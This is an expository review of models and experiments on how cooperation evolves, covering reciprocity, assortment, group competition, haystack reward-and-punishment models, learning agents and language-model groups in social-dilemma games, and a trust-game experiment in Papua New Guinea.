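Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each learning agent an artificial genotype and added its partners' payoffs to its own reward, weighted by h, the fraction of genes they shared. In one experiment, 64 agents with different genotypes played prisoner's dilemmas and could recognise one another. They learned to cooperate with partners for whom h exceeded c/b. In another, agents could not recognise their partners, and they cooperated more often when they interacted mostly within communities that shared a genotype.

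This is weaker evidence for Hamilton's rule than the similar robot result. An agent rewarded in this way earns more by cooperating whenever hb exceeds c, so the experiment mainly shows that agents can learn to do what they are rewarded for. Also, h differs from r. If each gene has two variants, two random genotypes match at half of their genes on average, so h is 0.5. Hamilton's r counts only similarity above the population average, so it is 0 for random pairs. Agents with the artificial reward would therefore help an average stranger if b were more than twice c, whereas natural selection in a randomly mixed population would remove such help.

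In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) proved results about learning agents, which earlier researchers had mostly studied in simulations. Each agent has a single probability of cooperating, which it adjusts after several rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. If agents always change partners after a round, or always keep them, the population learns to defect. Keeping a partner does not help in this model because agents cannot respond to what the partner did.

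Cooperation can increase if two agents stay together only when both have cooperated. An agent that cooperates is then more likely to keep a cooperative partner for the next round. With two rounds, cooperation increases if

b × variance > 2c,

where the variance is that of the agents' probabilities of cooperating. If half the agents cooperate 90 per cent of the time and half 10 per cent, the variance is 0.16 and b must be more than 12.5 times c. If the probabilities are instead 60 and 40 per cent, b must be more than 200 times c. The variance can never exceed 0.25, so two rounds are not enough unless b is more than eight times c, though longer interactions make the condition easier to meet. Russell and colleagues also found that separating all pairs except those in which both agents defected works equally well over two rounds. Here the variation is between individuals, and the partner rule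 creates the assortment.

*Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven, 2026) also divides each agent's controller into shared and private parts. It simulates colonies of moving agents that can gather resources by slowing down or exchange them on contact. Selection between colonies acted on the shared part and on the rule for mutating offspring, while birth and death within a colony acted on each agent's private connections. Both ways of obtaining resources remained in use as agents came and went, and exchange became more common even though selection between colonies did not reward it directly. Most of the benefit came from the shared part of the controller, and the evolved mutation rule added a little. The study is more about the division of roles than cooperation, because resources passed automatically from richer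 agents to poorer ones and no agent had to choose to help.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in groups of five on Cleanup and Harvest, with added hidden rules such as which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste. Each group stayed together for five trials. Its members kept notes from one trial to the next but could not communicate. There was no pooling or selection, so any change came from what the agents learned about the game and one another.

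Most groups became less cooperative with experience. For nearly every model, fewer agents did most of the cleaning in later trials of the new version of Cleanup, and some agents wrote that they could rely on others to do it. In the new Harvest, every group exhausted the orchard in every trial. Groups made up entirely of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in both games and kept the orchard alive longest.

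The researchers also put five different models in one group. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped, and it earned far less than it had among copies of itself. The models that cleaned least gained most. Groups made up only of the cooperative model did best, but that model lost out in a mixed group. These are the two conditions for Simpson's paradox. The experiment did not include the remaining step, in which successful groups would supply more of the next population. It also sampled only three versions of each game, so it gives only a rough estimate of how large the differences are.

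In Harvest, Claude Opus 5.5 at first left apples to regrow, but it stopped once it had seen the other models strip the patches, and its advantage disappeared. Neither the bacteria nor the robots could respond to their companions' behavior in this way.

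## Reciprocity among agents who tend to meet their own type

Theorists usually study agents with memory in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, the same two agents play again with probability δ, the continuation probability. A game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or five if δ is 0.8. The end has to be uncertain because if both agents knew which round was the last, neither would have a reason to cooperate in it. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

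The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won a computer tournament of 200-round games run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Against a partner who always defects, it loses c once and then defects too. The total payoffs over a whole game, to the agent named on the left, are:

| | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects |
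|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | (b − c)/(1 − δ) | −c |
| Always defect | b | 0 |

A lone defector in a population of tit-for-tat players earns b from each partner and nothing more. Tit for tat resists such defectors if (b − c)/(1 − δ) is greater than b, which simplifies to

δ > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the continuation probability δ must be more than one third. At δ = 0.8, two tit-for-tat players who meet earn 10 each, while a defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns 3.

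Tit for tat has more trouble getting started, because a rare tit-for-tat player among defectors loses c to every partner and gains nothing. With the same numbers, tit for tat must make up more than an eighth of the population before it earns more than defection.

### Indirect invasion

The condition δ > c/b assumes that everyone except the defector plays tit for tat. In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) studied a much larger set of strategies, where mutation can produce any strategy that a finite automaton can carry out. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states. Each state prescribes a move, and the moves in each round determine the next state. Tit for tat needs two states and unconditional cooperation needs one.

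Populations in this model never settled down. They oscillated between cooperation and defection, and defection was substantially more frequent. The cause is what van Veelen and colleagues call indirect invasion. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, it can happen as follows:

1. Everyone plays tit for tat, so everyone always cooperates and earns 10.
2. A mutant appears that cooperates unconditionally. It behaves exactly like the others and also earns 10, so its share of the population drifts up or down by chance.
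3. A defector appears. It earns 15 from each unconditional cooperator and 3 from each tit-for-tat player. If unconditional cooperators have drifted above 58 per cent, the defector earns more than 10 on average and its descendants spread.
4. Defectors take over if too few tit-for-tat players are left to stop them.

Defectors could not have invaded at the first step. While nobody defects, readiness to retaliate does not affect anyone's payoff, so selection does not preserve it.

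More sophisticated strategies do not solve the problem. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) explains that every equilibrium of the repeated game has a neutral mutant whose spread allows some other strategy to invade. Defection is also vulnerable, because a strategy that defects first and then copies its partner is neutral among defectors, and if it becomes common, more cooperative strategies can spread. The same paper describes simulations by García and van Veelen in which such indirect invasions made up more than 80 per cent of the transitions between strategies in populations above 500, and up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000.

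If cooperation always collapses eventually, its average level depends on how often it arises and how often it collapses, and the supply of mutants affects both. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) finds that, when agents remember one round, high levels of cooperation normally require a benefit more than twice the cost, but at intermediate mutation rates a benefit barely above the cost is enough. Mutation keeps the population diverse, which makes defectors easier to dislodge, and a mixed community of cooperators is more resilient than a uniform one.

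Rand and Nowak report in *Human cooperation* that people playing repeated games in the laboratory usually learn to cooperate more when another round is more likely. Across 14 experimental conditions, cooperation was more frequent where tit for tat would do better against defection in an evenly mixed population. With b = 3 and c = 1, tit for tat does better than defection in such a population if δ is above one half. This is good evidence that people respond to repetition, but it does not contradict the simulations. A laboratory session is probably too short for unconditional cooperators to drift to a majority, and the subjects arrive with habits from a world where people do not meet at random.

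### Adding a little assortment

Van Veelen and colleagues then let agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance. In the simplest version, an agent meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise, so r is the same measure of assortment as in Hamilton's rule.

A rare tit-for-tat player now meets another one with probability r. It earns more than the surrounding defectors if

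r(b − c)/(1 − δ) > (1 − r)c.

When δ is 0, this reduces to rb > c, Hamilton's rule for a single encounter. Repetition multiplies the gain from meeting a fellow cooperator, but tit for tat loses to a defector only once. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation in a single encounter requires r above 0.33, but with five rounds on average, tit for tat can spread when rare if r is above 0.09.

The difference is large for groups formed by chance. In the bacterial experiments, r was about 0.12 when each well had around ten founders. At that level, unconditional cooperation needs a benefit more than 8 times the cost, while agents with memory who played five rounds on average would need a benefit only about 2.5 times the cost.

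Assortment also makes indirect invasion harder, because a defector sometimes meets another defector and earns nothing. The next table uses the payoffs above with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8.

| Assortment r | Share tit for tat needs to spread among defectors | Share of unconditional cooperators that lets defectors invade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 58% |
| 0.05 | 5.9% | 63% |
| 0.1 | Spreads from rarity | 68% |
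| 0.2 | Spreads from rarity | 79% |
| 0.3 | Spreads from rarity | 94% |
| Above 0.33 | Spreads from rarity | Defectors cannot invade |

A small amount of assortment does more to end defection than to protect cooperation. At r = 0.1, unconditional cooperators can still drift to 68 per cent and let defectors in, but a few tit-for-tat players can then start the recovery. This fits the main result of van Veelen and colleagues that repetition with only a little assortment leads to high levels of cooperation, mostly through conditional strategies. The table covers only three strategies, while their model allows infinitely many.

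Above r = 0.33, a population that cooperates unconditionally can resist defectors without retaliating, so memory loses its main advantage.

Repetition can even reduce cooperation when assortment is this strong, according to *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), a press release from the Max Planck Society. This is because reciprocity can protect defection as well as cooperation. Suppose everyone defects in odd rounds, cooperates in even rounds, and permanently stops cooperating with any partner who breaks this pattern. With r = 0.4 and the other numbers unchanged, members of this population earn 4.4 per game. A rare tit-for-tat player earns only 3.4, and a rare unconditional cooperator earns 1, because most of their partners punish them for cooperating in the first round. If each pair met only once, cooperators would take over at this level of assortment.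 García's recipe for human cooperation was therefore "a bit of structure and a lot of repetition".

These results are about pairs. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente, in *Hunter-Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, accept that modest relatedness can allow reciprocity in pairs to spread from rarity, but write that it is unclear whether this holds in larger groups. A rare conditional cooperator in a large group benefits from cooperating only if the group contains enough others like it, which is usually not the case when r is small.

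Agents can also create assortment by leaving their partners. *Repeated games with partner choice* models a strategy that stays with partners of its own type and leaves defectors. Defectors therefore keep returning to the pool of unmatched agents, where they mostly meet other defectors. This protects the strategy only weakly while defectors are rare, because the pool then contains few of them.

### When the partner is also the rival

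*Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) shows that keeping agents in small, stable groups can reduce cooperation, even though such groups promote assortment and repetition, which both help cooperators.

Each agent in their model plays an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with every other member of its group. Its strategy depends only on what both players did in the previous round, which allows 16 deterministic strategies. Players occasionally make a move by mistake. Agents mostly imitate successful members of their own group, sometimes members of other groups, and very rarely try a random strategy. The groups never mix or replace one another, but successful strategies can spread between them by imitation.

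The researchers kept the total population at 120 and compared a single group with 60 groups of two. With a cost of 1, the pairs cooperated more when b was 1.5, the single group cooperated more when b was 3, and nearly everyone cooperated in both when b was 6. To find out why, they repeated the analysis with five representative strategies. The table gives each strategy's average share of the population.

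| | Always defect | Tit for tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Always cooperate | Cooperate only after both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 pairs, b = 1.5 | 51% | 26% | 8% | 4% | 11% |
| One group of 120, b = 1.5 | 84% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| 60 pairs, b = 3 | 43% | 22% | 15% | 4% | 17% |
| One group of 120, b = 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if its partner cooperated and changes it if its partner defected. Two such players soon return to cooperation after a mistake, whereas two tit-for-tat players can fall into a long series of retaliations. In a game that never ends, even rare mistakes mean that tit-for-tat pairs cooperate only half the time.

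At b = 3, two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 2 per round each. If one of them instead faces an agent that cooperates only after a round in which both defected, the pair settles into a three-round cycle: both cooperate, then only the win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates, then both defect. The exploiter averages 1.67 per round and its partner 0.33.

In a group of 120, the exploiter earns 1.67, less than the 2 that the others earn from one another. In a group of two, the only other member is the victim, who earns 0.33 and is therefore likely to copy the exploiter. Both then earn only 1 per round, which makes other groups less likely to imitate them. If imitation responds equally strongly to payoffs inside and outside the group, the exploiter's advantage inside groups is larger than this disadvantage between groups unless b exceeds 5. This explains why pairs did no harm at b = 6.

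At b = 1.5, the same comparison with a single partner helps cooperation. A tit-for-tat player paired with a defector earns as much as the defector over a long game, so it has an even chance of taking over the group. Its group then earns more than groups of defectors, and others copy tit-for-tat. When the population was split into pairs, a single tit-for-tat player had a 46 per cent chance of taking over a population of defectors, compared with 18 per cent in one large group.

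Murase and colleagues also let random changes of strategy happen about as often as imitation between groups, so that different groups could use different strategies at the same time. Agents in 100 pairs then cooperated about half the time, whatever the benefit. In a single group of 200, cooperation ranged from hardly any to nearly full, depending on the benefit.

Small groups thus help reciprocators meet one another, but they also reward agents for doing better than their partners rather than for doing well. Groups of two are the most extreme case. Pooling should reduce this problem, because agents then compete with the whole population and not only with those they have played.

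### Reciprocity with competition between groups

In Murase and colleagues' model, individuals copy one another and groups do not compete directly. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (Cooney, 2020) adds reciprocity to the model of many large groups in which high-payoff groups copy themselves. In one version, each group contains tit-for-tat players and defectors. In another, cooperators cooperate unconditionally but tend to meet other cooperators within their group.

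As before, λ is the strength of competition between groups, and θ describes how few groups start out almost fully cooperative. Putting the payoffs of the repeated game into Cooney's general formula gives the least competition between groups that lets cooperation last:

λ = θ(c − δb)/(b − c).

With assortment instead of repetition, the formula is the same except that r replaces δ. A 20 per cent chance of another round therefore helps exactly as much as a 20 per cent chance of meeting one's own type. With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, either one lowers the required λ from 0.5 to 0.2.

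When δ is above c/b, the game inside each group becomes a stag hunt. Tit for tat then spreads in any group where its share exceeds a threshold, and if some groups start above that threshold, even very weak competition between groups eventually leads to full cooperation. At δ = 0.8 the threshold is one eighth. Tit-for-tat players who made up 10 per cent of one large population would therefore die out. But if the same population were split into separate groups, some with 15 per cent and others with 5 per cent, tit for tat would take over the groups that started with 15 per cent, and those groups would then replace the rest.

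Repetition can also remove the "shadow of lower-level selection", the limit on cooperation that arises when mixed groups have the highest average payoff. In the earlier example with b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators each earned 0.5 because their efforts overlapped, while a cooperator and a defector together earned 2. If the chance of another round is at least one half, two tit-for-tat players together earn at least 2 over the whole game. A tit-for-tat player and a defector still earn 2, because the tit-for-tat player stops cooperating after the first round. Fully cooperative groups then do best, so competition between groups no longer stops short of the highest payoff.

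Cooney's comparison leaves unconditional cooperators out of the repeated game, so indirect invasion cannot occur. If they were included, their share of a fully cooperative group could rise by drift and let defectors back in. Competition between groups might then replace the groups that collapse, but the two-strategy model cannot show how often this would have to happen.

### Rewards and punishments in haystacks

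Reciprocity in all these models depends on knowing what a particular partner did. Herold (2010), in *Carrot or Stick*, shows that staying together can help cooperation even if agents never recognise one another. Groups of proposers and responders form at random from a very large population and stay together for T periods. In each period, every proposer meets a random, anonymous responder from its group and either cooperates or defects. The responder can then give up some of its own payoff to reward cooperation or punish defection, or it can do nothing. After the T periods, all the groups mix, and types with higher average payoffs become more common.

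The payoffs in Herold's example, which Sawa (2022), in *The Evolution of Preferences in a Haystack Model with Finite Populations*, also uses, are:

| Proposer's move | Responder's move | Proposer earns | Responder earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Nothing | 0 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Reward | 2 | 4 |
| Defect | Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Defect | Punish | −1 | −1 |

A responder always earns more in a given encounter by neither rewarding nor punishing. But proposers learn how common rewarders and punishers are in their group, and they cooperate if there are enough. In a single large population, rewarders would become less common, because they would give up some of their own payoff to reward proposers while everyone benefited from the resulting cooperation. In a small group, one more rewarder can change how all the proposers behave.

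Suppose each group has three proposers and three responders, and responders can only reward or do nothing. Proposers cooperate if at least two of the three responders are rewarders. For the proposers in its group to cooperate, a rewarder needs only one other rewarder there, while a self-interested responder needs two. If a share x of responders are rewarders, a rewarder earns 4(2x − x²) on average and a self-interested responder earns 5x². Rewarders earn more until they make up 89 per cent of responders, at which point the two types coexist.

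With punishment instead of reward, the outcome depends on the initial share of punishers. If they make up less than 9 per cent of responders, they decline, because they are mostly in groups of defectors and lower their own payoffs by punishing them. Above 9 per cent, they spread until all responders are punishers. Once proposers cooperate, being willing to punish barely reduces a responder's payoff, whereas rewarders have to keep giving rewards.

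Groups have to be small for this to work well. With nine responders in each group, a single responder less often tips the balance:

| Responders per group | Share at which rewarders settle | Share punishers need before they spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 9% |
| 9 | 66% | 32% |

If responders can either reward or punish, rewarders can help punishers overcome this barrier. When groups have three members and 89 per cent of responders are rewarders, proposers usually cooperate in the hope of a reward. A rare punisher benefits from this without giving rewards, and the threat of punishment gives proposers in its group another reason to cooperate. It earns 4.93 on average, compared with 3.95 for the other two types. Herold finds that punishers can then replace both other types, so rewards may have made a population's cooperation possible even if nobody gives them any more.

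Groups in this model must stay isolated long enough for proposers to learn what the responders around them are like. Herold shows that simple learning from past payoffs is enough, and that slow evolution within groups barely changes the results. Haystack models with several generations of breeding also require a minimum isolation time, but for a different reason.

Sawa studied the same game in a finite population where mutation keeps introducing new preferences, so even a stable population eventually changes. The population spends nearly all its time in the all-punisher state if it is less likely to leave that state than the state where everyone is self-interested. Rewarders never dominate in the long run, but they can make the move to punishment more likely. Sawa also let responders choose between mild, moderate and severe punishments. Each was strong enough to deter defection, and harsher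 ones lowered the responder's own payoff at least as much as milder ones. Sawa found that this wider choice can make cooperation less stable.

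## Repetition and group competition together

People often help strangers they do not expect to meet again. One explanation is that human psychology evolved in small groups, where most people met repeatedly. Someone who mistook a lasting relationship for a single meeting could lose years of cooperation, a much greater loss than doing a favour that was never returned. Selection would then have favoured people who treat a stranger, especially one from their own group, as a possible long-term partner. Another explanation is that groups competed, and those whose members helped one another tended to win.

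Efferson and colleagues tested both explanations with simulations and an experiment in Papua New Guinea. They conclude that neither repetition nor group competition reliably produces cooperation alone, but that the two together often do. They call this super-additive cooperation, because the combined effect is far larger than the sum of the separate effects.

### A game with degrees of cooperation

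Agents in this model choose how much to give. Two players start with one unit each. The first mover gives any part of its unit to the second mover, who then gives back any part of its own unit. Each gift doubles in value on the way. If the first mover gives x and the second mover gives y, they end up with

1 − x + 2y and 1 + 2x − y.

Both end up with 2 if they give everything, and with 1 if they give nothing. The benefit of a gift is always twice its cost, so by Hamilton's rule unconditional giving would require r above one half. Members of the same group in small-scale societies are much less closely related than that.

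A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's latest transfer. In the main version of the model, the rule is a straight line set by two numbers, the response to receiving nothing and the response to receiving everything. These four examples cover the main types:

| Strategy | Gives after receiving 0 | Gives after receiving 0.5 | Gives after receiving 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
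| Strict escalator | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Lenient escalator | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Ambiguous reciprocator | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| De-escalator | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Escalators give more than they received whenever they can, so two of them playing each other end up giving everything. De-escalators give less than they received, and two of them end up giving nothing. Ambiguous reciprocators give more than they received after a small gift and less after a large one. When two of the ambiguous reciprocators in the table play each other, they settle at gifts of one third.

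### How ambiguous reciprocity undermines repetition

The simulated population has 40 groups of 24. In every generation, either 8 or 16 members of each group migrate to other groups. To study repetition alone, Efferson and colleagues paired agents at random within their groups for 100 interactions and left out competition between groups.

High opening transfers and escalation often spread at first. But once everyone opens by giving everything, strict and lenient escalators behave alike, because neither receives a small gift to respond to. Selection between them is then very weak, so the population drifts.

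The difference matters when an ambiguous reciprocator appears. In this example, the escalator moves first and opens with 1:

| Interaction | Strict escalator gives | Ambiguous partner returns | Lenient escalator gives | Ambiguous partner returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
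| Eventually | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.57 |

Two escalators each earn 2 per interaction. An ambiguous player eventually earns 1.65 with a strict escalator, so it cannot spread among strict escalators. With a lenient escalator it earns 2.26, because its partner keeps giving nearly everything.

Over a long game, giving less pays only against an escalator that gives more than 0.5 after receiving nothing. At exactly 0.5, a partner that gives 0.1 less saves 0.1, but the escalator then gives 0.05 less and, because gifts double, the partner loses 0.1. In the simulations, the equilibrium degree of escalation often resisted ambiguous reciprocity, but vulnerable degrees were so close that a tiny amount of drift was enough to reach them.

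A de-escalator would also profit from lenient escalators. But ambiguous players probably appear first because an escalator can become ambiguous just by lowering its response to a full gift, whereas it must change both numbers in its response rule to become a de-escalator.

Ambiguous players do not last. They earn 1.33 each in a population of their own kind, but the de-escalator in the table earns 1.38 among them. Once de-escalators are common, they earn only 1 from each other, but an ambiguous player among them earns 0.95, so ambiguous players cannot return. This collapse resembles indirect invasion in the prisoner's dilemma, since in both cases drift among cooperators allows invasion by a strategy they could previously resist.

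Cooperative reciprocity therefore often spread in the simulations but never persisted. Extending the game from 100 to 1,000 interactions made little or no difference, and cooperation remained very low when gifts quadrupled in value. Reducing migration almost to zero helped only slightly.

This last result contrasts with van Veelen and colleagues' finding that repetition and a little assortment together lead to high cooperation. Besides the graded gifts, one difference is that Efferson and colleagues' agents compete to reproduce within their groups. Low migration makes an agent more closely related to its partners but also to its competitors, which removes part of the advantage that relatedness gives cooperators.

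### Why group competition also fails alone

Efferson and colleagues studied group competition by pairing up the groups in each generation. Every agent played one game with a member of its own group and one with a member of the paired group, using a separate strategy for each. The two groups then competed on rare occasions, and less often the more alike they were. A descendant of the winning group replaced the losing group. Such a contest could represent a war, a struggle over a scarce resource, or the spread of one group's culture at the expense of another's.

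The group with more resources was more likely to win. The researchers varied how strongly resources affected the outcome, using sensitivities of 0, 10, 25 and 100. At 0, resources made no difference.

Cooperation within groups evolved only when sensitivity was 100, only 8 members of each group could migrate, and they migrated before the games instead of after them. In all other cases the agents cooperated little or not at all.

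Migration makes groups more alike, and even eight migrants per generation is far more than Traulsen and Nowak's formula allows when the benefit is only twice the cost. Migrants also take their earnings with them, such as better health or new skills. Suppose half the groups consist of full cooperators and half of defectors, and games within the groups leave each cooperative group with 48 units and each defecting group with 24. If eight members of each group then leave and migrants from the whole population replace them, the totals become 44 and 28. With 16 migrants the totals become 40 and 32, so the cooperative groups lose two thirds of their lead before any contest takes place, even though they produced just as much.

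Even when groups differ, the cooperative ones may not gain. If groups stay where they are, cooperative groups often compete with their own equally cooperative descendants. This is the cancellation effect that Akdeniz and van Veelen described. The richer group can also lose by chance. In an earlier version of the paper, Efferson and colleagues give the example of a rival group with an unusually talented strategist.

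Given these results, evidence that early humans fought often would not be enough to establish that group selection favoured cooperation. Researchers would also need to know which groups fought each other and who died.

### Combining the two

In the joint condition, agents play 100 interactions with a partner from their own group and one with an outsider, and groups compete as before. Efferson and colleagues measure cooperation within groups by the average surplus per agent in each interaction. It is 0 if nobody gives anything and 1 if everyone gives everything. The table summarises the levels for strategies with two-number response rules:

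| Migrants per group | When they migrate | Repetition alone | Group competition alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Before the games | Very low | Substantial only at sensitivity 100 | High, even well below sensitivity 100 |
| 8 | After the games | Very low | Little or none | Far above the sum of the two |
| 16 | Before the games | Very low | Little or none | Far above the sum of the two |
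| 16 | After the games | Very low | Little or none | No large extra gain |

The last row shows that the combination has limits. When two thirds of each group leave with their earnings just before the contests, cooperative groups have few earnings left to help them win. But when 16 migrants moved before the games, the combination could produce high cooperation even if groups never changed location and all agents began selfish. Starting with generous reciprocators instead gave nearly identical results.

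Repetition reduces the advantage of giving nothing, which group competition has to overcome. In a one-shot game, a second mover gains 1 by returning nothing to a fully generous partner. In a long game against an escalator that gives 0.6 after receiving nothing, a player who never gives earns 2.2 per interaction instead of 2, a gain of 0.2. If the escalator gives 0.4, the same player earns 0.2 less than 2.

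Group competition works against the strategies that repetition cannot keep out. Suppose half the members of a group are lenient escalators and half are ambiguous reciprocators, as in the earlier table. The ambiguous reciprocators earn about 1.8 per interaction and the escalators about 1.6, so ambiguous reciprocity spreads inside the group. But the mixed group averages 1.7, while a group of only escalators averages 2, so the mixed group is more likely to lose a contest between them.

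This worked even though only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies lay between groups. Even if r were as high as 0.07, Hamilton's rule would favour unconditional giving only if the benefit were about 14 times the cost, and in this game it is about twice the cost. The small variation between groups was enough here because repetition had already made cooperation nearly stable.

This model is quite different from the haystack model, where long isolation gives groups time to diverge. Here a third or two thirds of every group leaves each generation, and the population never mixes completely. Partners stay together long enough to respond to each other, but their groups need not stay closed.

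### The experiment in Papua New Guinea

The researchers tested whether people behave in one-shot games as the joint model predicts. The participants were adults from two horticultural groups in the Western Highlands, the Ngenika and the Perepka, who lived about 30 kilometres apart. Each group knew of the other, but nobody remembered any hostilities between them. The researchers chose the region because state institutions have relatively little influence there, so social norms and group ties govern much of daily life. One researcher, Helen Bernhard, had lived in the area for 15 years and spoke the local language, Tok Pisin.

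The game was the same as in the simulations. Each player received five kina, about half of a high daily wage for informal labour. The first mover could give any whole number of kina, and the experimenter doubled the amount. Before learning what the first mover had given, the second mover decided how much to return for each of the six possible gifts. The experimenter then applied the decision that matched the actual gift and doubled the amount returned. Players knew which group their partner came from but not who the partner was.

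In all, 73 people played as first movers and 70 as second movers. About half of each had a partner from their own group and the others had a partner from the other group. Efferson and colleagues compared their choices with what the simulations predicted:

| Evolutionary history | Prediction for a partner from the same group | Prediction for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition alone | Low first gift, de-escalation | Low first gift, de-escalation |
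| Group competition alone, in most conditions | Low first gift, de-escalation | Low first gift, de-escalation |
| Both together, when cooperation evolves | High first gift, escalation | Low first gift, de-escalation |

The players behaved as the last row predicts. First movers gave much more to members of their own group than to outsiders, and the odds of a larger gift were about six times as high. Second movers returned more after larger gifts, whether the first mover was from their own group or the other one. But they tended to return more than they had received from their own group and less than they had received from the other group. The odds of a larger return gift were almost five times as high within the group.

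One small exception was the response to outsiders who gave nothing. Almost all second movers gave nothing back, but a few gave a little, which made the average response slightly ambiguous. The simulations produced a similar pattern because mutation and chance kept a few such strategies in the population.

### What the choices say about evolution

The experiment is good evidence of different kinds of reciprocity towards insiders and outsiders, but much weaker evidence about how they evolved. The simulations also produce generous escalation towards insiders and de-escalation towards outsiders under the three conditions that allow group competition to work alone, so the experiment cannot rule out that group competition alone produced both kinds of reciprocity. The argument against this explanation is that the necessary conditions are narrow, and nobody knows how common they were among early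 humans.

The choices also do not show whether people inherited these responses or learned them. A norm of generosity within the group, or an expectation that insiders will return gifts, could produce the same giving. The model partly allows for learned responses, since its contests can represent cultural replacement. But a study of two societies at one time cannot reconstruct the contests that the model assumes, and other societies may behave differently.

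People can also respond to group competition immediately, without any evolution. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* found that contests between groups in the laboratory greatly increased contributions to a public goods game and raised average earnings, even though the groups were new in every round. The players in Papua New Guinea faced no such contest, so immediate incentives do not explain their generosity. But cooperation during a real conflict would tell researchers little about ancestral psychology, because it could be a response to the immediate incentives.

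The model also leaves out part of the hypothesis that people mistake single meetings for lasting relationships, because its agents do not have to guess whether they will meet again. Efferson and colleagues argue that this makes conditions more favourable to repetition, and that repetition cannot explain cooperation with strangers if it cannot sustain cooperation between long-term partners. Zefferman had already challenged the uncertainty explanation directly in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*, and pointed to the benefits of a psychology adapted to norms.

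### How much depends on graded gifts

Whether repetition alone can sustain cooperation depends heavily on which strategies the model allows. When Efferson and colleagues used a single number for the response rule, agents could escalate, de-escalate or exactly match their partner's gift, but they could not be ambiguous. Cooperative reciprocity then spread and persisted under a wide range of conditions. According to the earlier version, this restriction makes the game similar to an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, because pairs soon settle on giving everything or nothing.

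The restriction would be hard to defend as realistic, because people can share some of their food and an ambiguous response requires no more memory than tit for tat. Allowing curved response rules changed little, so the result does not depend on the rules being linear.

Mistakes could also pose a problem because strict and lenient escalators behave alike only while everyone gives everything. Accidental small gifts should therefore reveal the difference and limit drift. The researchers repeated the whole study with gifts that varied around the intended amount. Repetition alone still failed with the more flexible strategies. It now also failed with the single-number rule over long but finite periods, because mistakes greatly slowed the spread of cooperation. Adding group competition therefore helped under a wider range of conditions.

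A later model shows that repetition alone can do much better in a game with only two moves. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated a single population whose strategies set the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome. In one version, the cost of cooperating was 95 per cent of the benefit. With strong selection, a population of 1,000 was highly cooperative nearly all the time when between 0.5 and 5 per cent of agents tried a random new strategy in each generation. Populations of 100 did much worse.

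Frequent mutation helped by keeping the larger populations diverse. A longer memory also helped. Agents that remembered two rounds reached the maximum payoff in all four kinds of social dilemma that Nowak studied, while those that remembered only one often failed in snowdrift games.

This contradicts any general claim that repetition cannot sustain cooperation without group competition. It does not refute the narrower result about graded gifts, since Nowak's agents either cooperate or defect in each round. Population size alone is unlikely to explain the contrast, because Efferson and colleagues' model has 960 agents across its 40 groups. But those agents compete to reproduce within groups of 24, while Nowak's can copy anyone in the population. Murase and colleagues' work on pairs suggests that this difference could matter, because agents in small groups can benefit from exploiting their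 partners.

Partners in Efferson and colleagues' model also have to stay together for all 100 interactions. *Repeated games with partner choice* lets agents leave their partners, and they reach higher levels of cooperation when they can. It would be worth testing whether partner choice also raises cooperation when gifts are graded, since an escalator could then leave an ambiguous partner instead of having to keep giving to it.

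### Little cooperation with outsiders

In the joint model, agents are generous to their own group but give outsiders little. If an agent opens with 0.2, the de-escalator in the earlier table returns 0.08. The pair's average surplus is 0.14, compared with 1 for two escalators. In this model, the combination of repetition and group competition sustains cooperation inside groups but leaves most of the possible gains between groups unused.

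The low gifts do not imply hatred of outsiders, because the worst an agent can do to an outsider in these games is give nothing, and many evolved strategies give slightly more. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* reports that people who favoured their own group when cooperating were neither more nor less likely to compete harder against its members. Some did both, and others did only one. Generosity toward group members and restraint in competing with them therefore seem to be separate tendencies.

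Efferson and colleagues attribute the de-escalation towards outsiders at least partly to drift. Agents play only one of their 101 interactions with an outsider, so selection on their responses to outsiders is weak. When outsiders open with small gifts, an agent's response to a large gift matters even less, so it can drift to an intermediate value, which makes the agent a de-escalator.

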